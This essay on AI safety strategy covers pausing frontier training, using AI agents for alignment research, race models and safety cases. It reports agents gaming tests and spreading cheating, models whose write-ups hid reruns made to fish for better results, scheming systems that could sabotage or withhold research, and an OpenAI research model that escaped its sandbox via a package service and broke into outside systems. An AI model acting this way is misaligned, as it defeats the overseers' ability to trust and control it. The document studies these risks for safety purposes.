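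In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. No incident prompted the delay that followed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that, before training its next generation of models, Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

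Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can still find better methods to use when the training run starts.

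The two assessments are compatible. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic a great deal commercially and still do little to slow AI down. Any safety benefit would come mostly from what the company does with the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay itself.

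The delay also comes before the new model exists, so researchers can't use the time to study it. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year. Six weeks of work then lowers it to 48.7%. In the very fast phase of our windfall example, when the risk halves in three months, the same six weeks would lower it to 36%. The timing is better for security, since a company has to protect a model from theft as soon as it exists.

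Anthropic's hold on general releases is closer to the late pause in Bostrom's models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the hold is meant to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. But a hold on releases alone doesn't stop a company from using a new model internally, for example to help build the next one. Bostrom's simple picture of a single launch doesn't fit this case well, which he partly recognises by describing the real process as more gradual.

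As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the company did this throughout the transition, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland and colleagues expect would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Repeated waits have a larger effect than a single delay because each one slows the cycle in which AI systems help build their successors.

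Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years. It doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems helping with the research. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Bostrom would hurry to build the system and stop just before using it widely. They disagree partly about how much weight future people deserve and partly about how much people can achieve in the last few months before wide use.

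Short waits may still be useful practice for longer ones, as Lifland and colleagues say of the 14-day rule. Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests on a new model but probably too short to invent better ones, so much of the benefit depends on what researchers have ready when the wait begins.

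## Using AI systems to do the safety research

A two-week wait would help far more if AI systems could do years of research in that time. If they soon can, they may do the work of today's alignment researchers much faster, and early human work would matter less than Bostrom thought in 2014. But developers can rely on the AI systems' research only if they know how to check it, and somebody has to work out how to do that beforehand.

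### OpenAI's plan of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. To align the automated researcher itself, the team wanted a training method that works even on tasks people find hard to judge. The team would then validate the resulting model and stress-test the whole process.

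OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Leike, one of its two leaders, moved to Anthropic. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). The system would set its own research questions and need less supervision, and the goal covers AI research in general.

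### Two views of early human work

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should direct the labour of the most advanced AI systems towards safety. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from the same year, explains how this changes the problem. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He now asks how hard it is to build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and he thinks it is much easier.

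If he is right, some early work loses most of its value. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment for three years, and AI systems then do another 100,000 researcher-years of work. We again use Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, with a difficulty somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Doubling the human work from 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points without the AI systems' work, but by only 0.3 points with it.

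This calculation assumes that the AI systems' research is sound. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw nobody notices in time. Early work that raised the chance of sound research from 50% to 60% would then add about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, as much as doubling all human research would add in a world without AI researchers.

Ordinary alignment research also still has some value as insurance. If people noticed the flaw and had time to fall back on their own results, doubling the human research would be worth nearly four points. That research protects much less against a flaw they don't notice.

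### How the work would pass to AI systems

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, set out a typical plan to find its weak points. They work at UK AISI. The plan has three stages:

1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
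2. The agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new generation to work on the one after it.
3. The agents do a larger share of the research each time. People hand over the main responsibility once agents are better than they are at every relevant task.

Because each generation of AI systems helps to assess the next, one bad assessment can make all the later ones unreliable. If each generation has a 5% chance of being a scheming system that passes its assessment, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is about 40%.

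Agents first take over the "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as writing the code for an experiment or improving a score. People keep the "fuzzy" tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable system. Later the agents also propose new lines of research, invent the measures of success and assemble the safety assessments. By then, people are more like a funding body that reads reports and decides who gets money.

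People can check an AI system's research by examining the work itself or the system that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to judging a string theory textbook by its claims or by the professors who wrote it and the reviewers who approved it. To examine the work, people can have other AI systems break it into smaller pieces or debate its merits in front of a human judge. To examine the system, they can study how it behaves in general. For example, researchers might train it on easy problems and see whether it does honest, competent work on medium ones. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do the same on hard problems, where they can't judge the answers.

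Carlsmith thinks people can stay involved when AI systems do the research. People could let the research run at full speed, read the results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem.

### Alignment research with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research from beginning to end. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than they are. A weak model judges which of two chat answers is better, and a stronger model learns from those judgements, some of which are wrong. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct judgements.

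In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and scored 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two areas the agents had not worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. When Anthropic staff tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, they found no significant improvement. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

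In a later experiment that was closer to practical use, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Public tests measured each fault, and Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, the average was 85%. Six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average, although they had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's.

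Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap using just over 2,000 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

So AI systems are already fast and cheap alignment researchers on problems where progress can be measured well. In the second experiment, a weaker model also improved a stronger one, which the hand-over plan requires at every stage. But the public tests cover faults that people have already learned to measure. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, and a system that hid its aims could also score well.

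### Research without a score

AI agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what a good answer would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then graded the results like conference submissions. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt, a subject close to alignment.

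Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' ideas, then dropped them after tests on data sets too small to be conclusive. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

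The agents also handled criticism badly. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts in every one of about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research, and they stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in much the same way.

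*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that could be scored but required a new idea. Two models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

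Both write-ups made the results look better than they were, because the models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good one. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs with a useless method will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

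Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution, and it still scored below the original. Since the models in both studies are now several versions old, the results are weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in a year.

AI can also speed up research that it can't do alone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted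 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every eight hours of human work.

People are therefore handing over safety research gradually. They already delegate the parts they can specify, but still choose the questions and judge the results themselves. It will be hard to know when agents are ready to take over those tasks too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

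### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues think research that looks convincing but is wrong could lead people to release a dangerous system, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They worry less about research that people can see is poor, which wastes time but does limited damage.

Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of error and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training removes those 90, so reviewers find no errors, but the research still contains the ten kinds they can't recognise.

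AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but only if someone thinks to look for it. The volume of research makes such mistakes harder to catch, because reviewers have to read more in less time.

Correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion if people treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose people start with even odds that a new system is scheming. They then receive ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same evidence in different forms, they count as one paper, and the chance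 is 33%. Papers by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies had the same training.

Human research has all these faults too, and scientists have usually corrected them through trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the failure that exposes an error might be the release of a misaligned system. Bostrom gave the same reason for solving the control problem in advance, and they in effect apply his argument to the research that assesses a superintelligence.

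Carlsmith is more hopeful because hidden errors also spoil commercial work, which gives companies a strong reason to learn how to get reliable research from AI systems in medicine, engineering and AI itself. However, he notes that a company can pay to repeat a failed training run but may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety assessment. He adds that companies may automate AI research long before biology, in which case the lessons from other sciences would come too late.

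### Cheating that spreads

A plan that uses thousands of AI researchers also depends on how they affect one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by writing code aimed at that test, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

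In the model Vaid used most, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated once the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record later cheated too. Agents can still learn how to pass from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but not if the system had already accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed.

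Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The tasks were all programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to real research teams. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

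They also make a shared forum like the one in Anthropic's first experiment look risky. Agents in that experiment did cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer without consulting the teacher. In the later experiment, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Developers could remove cheats from the shared record as well as marking them as rejected, since agents with an empty record seldom cheated unless their instructions stressed that passing the tests was enough.

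### Deliberate sabotage

All these failures can happen with AI systems that have no hidden plan. A scheming system could do the work badly on purpose, and checks that catch honest mistakes may then fail. Carlsmith compares this to an employer who can find an employee's accidental bugs but not ones the employee has tried to hide. A saboteur would only need to falsify the few results on which a release depends.

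A scheming system could also withhold its best work. People who can tell good research from bad would reject the bad work, but they would still lack the good work. They might conclude that a problem was too hard when the system already had a solution.

Carlsmith sees three ways around this. Systems capable of good alignment research may turn out not to scheme. If they do, developers may be able to detect the scheming and train it away. Failing that, developers could try to get useful research out of systems that they know or suspect are scheming, which he calls "quite scary". They would have to judge every result on its merits because they could no longer trust the system that produced it.

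The evidence on scheming is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' research, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The model's written reasoning revealed most of the cheating that Anthropic's monitor caught. Pachocki reports that developers are gradually losing the ability to rely on that reasoning. Sabotage by a later model might therefore be much harder to find.

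### Answers that people can check like a proof

AI systems can't yet reliably answer open research questions about language models, but they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This is partly because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a computer program checks many of the new ones. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and learn immediately which work.

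A proof that passes the check is also correct no matter who wrote it, so people could accept one even from a system they believed to be scheming. If safety questions had answers that could be checked this way, people could hand those questions to AI systems today.

Some do, in part. The questions in this table run from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Safety question | How to check an answer | What people still have to judge |
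|---|---|---|
| Does this program obey its written security rules? | A proof that a computer verifies | Whether the rules cover every danger |
| Does this training method reduce flattery? | Repeat it and score the model on new tests | Whether the tests measure the real fault |
| Can anything get past this safeguard? | A successful attack settles the matter | What to conclude if every attack fails |
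| Does this method find hidden aims? | Plant aims in other models and look for them | Whether aims that arise by themselves look similar |
| Will a superintelligence behave well once nobody can stop it? | No safe experiment exists | Nearly everything |

Evidence of danger is much easier to check than evidence of safety. One working attack shows that a safeguard is inadequate, even if a scheming system found it. Failed attacks, even many of them, may only mean that the attackers were weak or weren't trying. Carlsmith thinks research by AI systems could be very useful for producing evidence of danger, even if it never solves alignment. Such evidence could persuade governments and companies to slow down.

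A proof can also be correct but establish the wrong claim. If an AI system proved that its successor was safe, people would have to check that the proof's definition of "safe" matched what they meant, because no proof checker can do that.

The contrast with mathematics may partly have other causes. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists several reasons why AI might seem to speed up some fields more than others, including that companies may have spent more on training models for those fields and may keep discoveries about AI itself secret. If companies are keeping such discoveries secret, AI systems could be better at open-ended AI research than the published evidence suggests.

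Checking research may also be easier than doing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers recognised weaknesses that the agents failed to fix. Developers could perhaps train agents to do better research by rewarding work that such reviewers accept. But both papers in the study were bad, so it can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Carlsmith hopes that the parts of alignment research people can check will help them check the rest. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise models, how to look inside them and how their behaviour carries over to new tasks. People would use the results to build better checks for conceptual research, which they can now judge only by thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work without further progress. If researchers train a system on tasks they can judge and hope it becomes reliable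 on tasks they can't, they have no direct way to find out whether it did. In one small example, the results of Anthropic's method looked general, but the method failed on the company's real training system.

### What people need before the hand-over

People have to solve a problem before handing safety research over to AI systems if they need the answer to decide whether to trust those systems. If they left the problem to the same systems, they would have no independent reason to believe the solution. Applying this test to the failures described above gives a fairly short list of problems to solve first.

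| Needed first | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Good evidence that the first AI researchers are not scheming | A scheming system could falsify the research on scheming |
| Secure containment | The evidence about scheming may be wrong |
| Tests of research judgement on questions with known answers | People would otherwise be unable to tell sound conclusions from persuasive ones |
| A way to combine evidence that shares assumptions | Every decision to release a new generation depends on the combined estimate |
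| Grading and shared records that resist cheating | One accepted cheat can spread through a whole team |
| Guaranteed computing power, staff and time | Sound research comes too late if nobody has set these aside |

Researchers can start on most of these now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents' judgement on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. They also propose having non-experts supervise an AI system on questions that experts can answer, to see which methods of supervision lead the non-experts to the right conclusions. In a third proposal, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

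The last row of the table depends more on companies keeping a promise than on solving a research problem. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a plan and a public commitment of resources, but people who spoke to Fortune said the team never received the resources.

Much of the other work can wait until people have AI researchers they can trust. Those researchers can then find better training methods for known faults, run most of the large experiments and work on many questions of theory. Aligning systems far above human level can wait too, although this was the problem Bostrom most wanted solved beforehand. People first need a way to align and check systems roughly as capable as themselves, which is a smaller task if Carlsmith is right.

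People may not be able to finish the list. If they can't, they should not rely on AI systems for the research that determines whether superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith considers alternatives, including a long pause and ways of enhancing human researchers, such as brain emulation, but he doesn't think it wise to count on any of them.

In the formula for comparing projects, c is the chance that others would solve a problem in time anyway. Given the 2026 experiments, c should be high for almost any fault that can be scored reliably. If a team spends two years reducing flattery on a public test, an AI system will probably do the same work in a week before the team finishes. c should be much lower for designing the test, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

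## Whether developers use the solutions

AI systems may soon find new safety methods faster than people can, but even an excellent method won't help if the company that builds the first dangerous system doesn't use it. The company might refuse because the method is expensive, or because using it would let a competitor get ahead. Early research can weaken both reasons by making safety cheaper, but it can also have side effects that increase the danger.

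### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from building a system safely. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* treats it as a budget trade-off, because a developer can't spend the same money on both safety and performance.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated one part of the tax when it said that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If a company used half its computing power to run such models and monitored them all, the monitoring would take another tenth of the company's total computing power. OpenAI also had to move research jobs into more secure environments, and a significant number were still on hold in mid-August.

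In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt explains why the safety tax can change as a technology becomes more powerful. He measures the tax as the total investment safety requires divided by the total investment in capability. Some safety problems have a lasting solution that is cheap to apply. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect buildings much larger than the ones their inventors had in mind. Other problems grow with the technology. Each advance in computing gives attackers new ways to break in, so security work has to continue.

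Suppose developers have spent $10 billion on capability and need $1 billion of safety work, a tax of 10%. If that work solves the problem for good, the tax will be 1% by the time they have spent $100 billion on capability. If the problem grows in proportion to the technology, they will need $10 billion of safety work by then, and the tax will still be 10%.

Cotton-Barratt thinks most problems need a large effort at some stage and a smaller effort that continues forever, so the tax rises to a peak and later settles at a lower level. The height of the peak matters a great deal, because competitors who could all accept a permanent tax of 5% might not agree to 40% for two years. Early research can complete part of the large effort before competitors reach the peak.

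He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to cause a permanent disaster. One that escaped would struggle to gain much power, and could hardly run a leading AI laboratory in secret because that takes so much computing power. It might try to steer an AI company from inside, but the company can look for signs of this.

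Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of aligning their successors and people will know more about which approaches are dangerous.

While research moves at human speed, neither capability research nor safety research can get very far ahead of the other, and a strong superintelligence could probably automate both. Between those stages, AI systems may speed up capability research much more than safety research. Capability is easier to measure, which makes research on it easier to automate, and safety research may need more philosophical judgement.

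The 2026 experiments with AI researchers support the point about measurement, since the agents did far better on problems with a score. They also suggest a way to lower the peak, because good tests of alignment would let AI systems speed up safety research too. The point about philosophy is harder to settle. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay gave only a 30–40% chance that an aligned superintelligence would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic error. Cotton-Barratt replied that a weaker skill, reasoning well about complex factual questions that nobody can yet test, would be enough to keep systems aligned.

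He is not very confident about where the peak is, and he doesn't want researchers to neglect the systems that come before it. Those systems bring the first appreciable risk, and nobody can deal with it later. But he would like more political work now, so that companies and governments can agree on a high tax when they need to.

### Safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. It contains the full version of the race model that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*.

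Each of n teams wants to build the first powerful AI. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

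| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / (en) |
| Only their own capability | winner's capability / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | winner's lead over the second team / e |

Suppose everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead. The leading team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6.

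In the same model, a team normally gives up one unit of capability to be fully safe. If researchers find a method that halves this loss, a team's score becomes its capability minus half its safety level. Doubling every team's score doesn't change who wins, and the doubled score is twice the team's capability minus its safety level. Halving the loss therefore has the same effect as doubling µ.

The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1. With the original safety penalty, µ is also 1, so full safety sets a team back by as much as the gap between the best and worst possible teams.

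| Teams | What they know | Original cost | Half the cost | A quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | Nothing | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | Own capability | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 45% |

The risk falls in every row when skipping safety precautions gains a team less, even if the teams stay just as selfish. When five teams know everyone's capability, halving that gain lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. Halving the enmity between teams or reducing their number from five to two would have the same effect. Reducing the gain through technical research may be the easiest of the three, because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or merge. Armstrong and colleagues were less hopeful about changing µ, since they thought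 the technology largely determined it, but they suggested directing research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little.

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and safety precautions barely slow them down. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

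The race is also more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. Today's leading companies are probably closest to this case, since they release models often and outsiders compare them within days. They are also only a few months apart, so the leader can take few precautions without losing its lead.

A more recent model suggests that secrecy can be harmful too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep holding back. The two results are compatible because they assume different options for the teams. In the 2013 model, teams choose a safety level once and can't make agreements. Firms that decide repeatedly can agree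 to go slowly, but each needs to see that the other is keeping its word.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that the simplifying assumptions of the 2013 model may not match real races. For example, the model assumes that there is a single finish line and that more safety always means less speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives reasons why competition doesn't always reduce safety, such as that customers pay for reliable products and courts can hold companies liable for harm. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and at least one company has planned for it. OpenAI's safety framework says the company may adjust its standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules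 amid AI race*.

### When lower risk brings an earlier launch

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can keep racing forever when the shared risk is low, but not when it is high. A partial solution that makes AI look less dangerous could therefore start a race that firms had avoided out of fear.

Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy a superintelligence shows a related problem. Like McAleese, Binder weighs safety progress against the other dangers people face while they wait. If b is the yearly risk from those other dangers and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk of deployment, the best time to deploy is when that risk has fallen to

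b / (b + r)

Suppose research lowers the risk from deploying AI by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity as a whole should deploy once the risk is down to about 1%. But a government may care mostly about its own survival. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, then by the same formula it would deploy at a risk of about 9%.

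Because of this difference, publishing a safety method can raise the total risk. For example, a careful developer might deploy only when the risk from its system is down to 1%. It has a method that reduces the risk to 3%, and it needs another 11 years to reach 1%. A government without the method has a system with a 40% risk and needs about 15 years to reach 9%, the most it will accept, so the careful developer will deploy first. If the developer publishes its method, the government's risk falls to 3% and it deploys at once. Publication then raises the total risk from about 2%, which includes other dangers during the 11-year wait, to 3%.

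If the government's system instead had a 20% risk without the method, its risk would fall to 9% in eight years, and the government would deploy it before the careful developer was ready. Publishing the method would then lower the risk at deployment from 9% to 3%. So the effect, known as risk compensation, does harm only if a more careful developer would otherwise have deployed first. In a close race among companies with similar standards, publication will usually help.

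The government in this example knows that its system has a 3% chance of ending humanity and accepts that risk because of what it stands to gain. An agreement on the highest acceptable risk might solve this problem. Better measurements of risk would not, because nobody in the example misjudges the danger.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Safety research can also backfire by making AI systems more capable, which brings the danger sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a system that understands the world better is more capable but also less likely to cause harm by accident. They want researchers to report how their work affects general capability as well as safety, and to choose work that improves safety more than it would have improved anyway.

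Training from human feedback is the most disputed example. Critics argue that it made chatbots useful enough to attract large investments, so more powerful systems arrived sooner. They add that it mainly changed models' surface behavior and left the harder parts of alignment to be solved later, in less time.

Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended it in 2023. He thought companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, such as training them to imitate good answers. If safety researchers had held back, he argued, people would have taken longer to realize what the models could do, and progress might have been more abrupt when they did. The method also gave researchers models that follow instructions, which are much easier to use in experiments on oversight.

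The dispute depends largely on how long companies would have taken to find an alternative. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk. If so, a method that brings superintelligence forward by six months adds half a point, and it is worth having only if it removes more than that. If companies would have found something similar within a month, the method adds less than a tenth of a point. The shorter delay seems more likely, since other researchers were already working on learning from preferences in 2017.

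A strict rule against safety methods that also improve capabilities would also make adoption harder. Training from human feedback made products better, so developers gained overall from using it. A method that improves only safety always takes some resources, which gives developers in a race a reason to leave it out.

### Known methods and actual practice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods that already existed. It adds that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable. Its clearest example is sexual abuse material, which researchers know fairly well how to filter out of training data and detect afterwards. The main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

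OpenAI's most serious incident of the year also involved familiar weaknesses. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how a research model got past its restrictions during a hacking test in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The model used an internal service for storing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and reached the internet through the same service. Afterwards OpenAI began removing vulnerable shared services and reducing unnecessary access rights, both long-standing advice in computer security. The company already had a way to monitor its models but had not used it in every training run that involved tools.

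The monitoring worked better in September, when an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the job. OpenAI had put much more effort into detecting problems than into being able to stop them quickly. It then paused its most capable models for eleven days, and it now has a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

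Safety practices also vary widely between companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the best overall grade and OpenAI the best grade for assessing risks. It gives failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). Mistral came last even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. The grades partly reward transparency, so a company that keeps its safety work secret may do more of it than its grade suggests. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a method used by the most careful company may be missing at the company that builds the decisive system.

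### Safety cases

OpenAI has started to make its own progress depend on evidence of safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts:

- the objectives that a safe system has to meet
- the arguments that it meets them
- the evidence for those arguments
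- the scope, or the conditions under which the case holds

Developers can argue that a weak system is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, and they can support this with tests for dangerous abilities. More capable systems need a different argument, such as that safeguards would stop the system from causing a catastrophe or that its aims are sound, and these arguments are much harder to support.

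In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. The company described full safety cases as a goal, since new abilities make AI harder to predict than aircraft. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that this work makes research more expensive and asked other companies to do it too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were then discussing a joint body to set standards.

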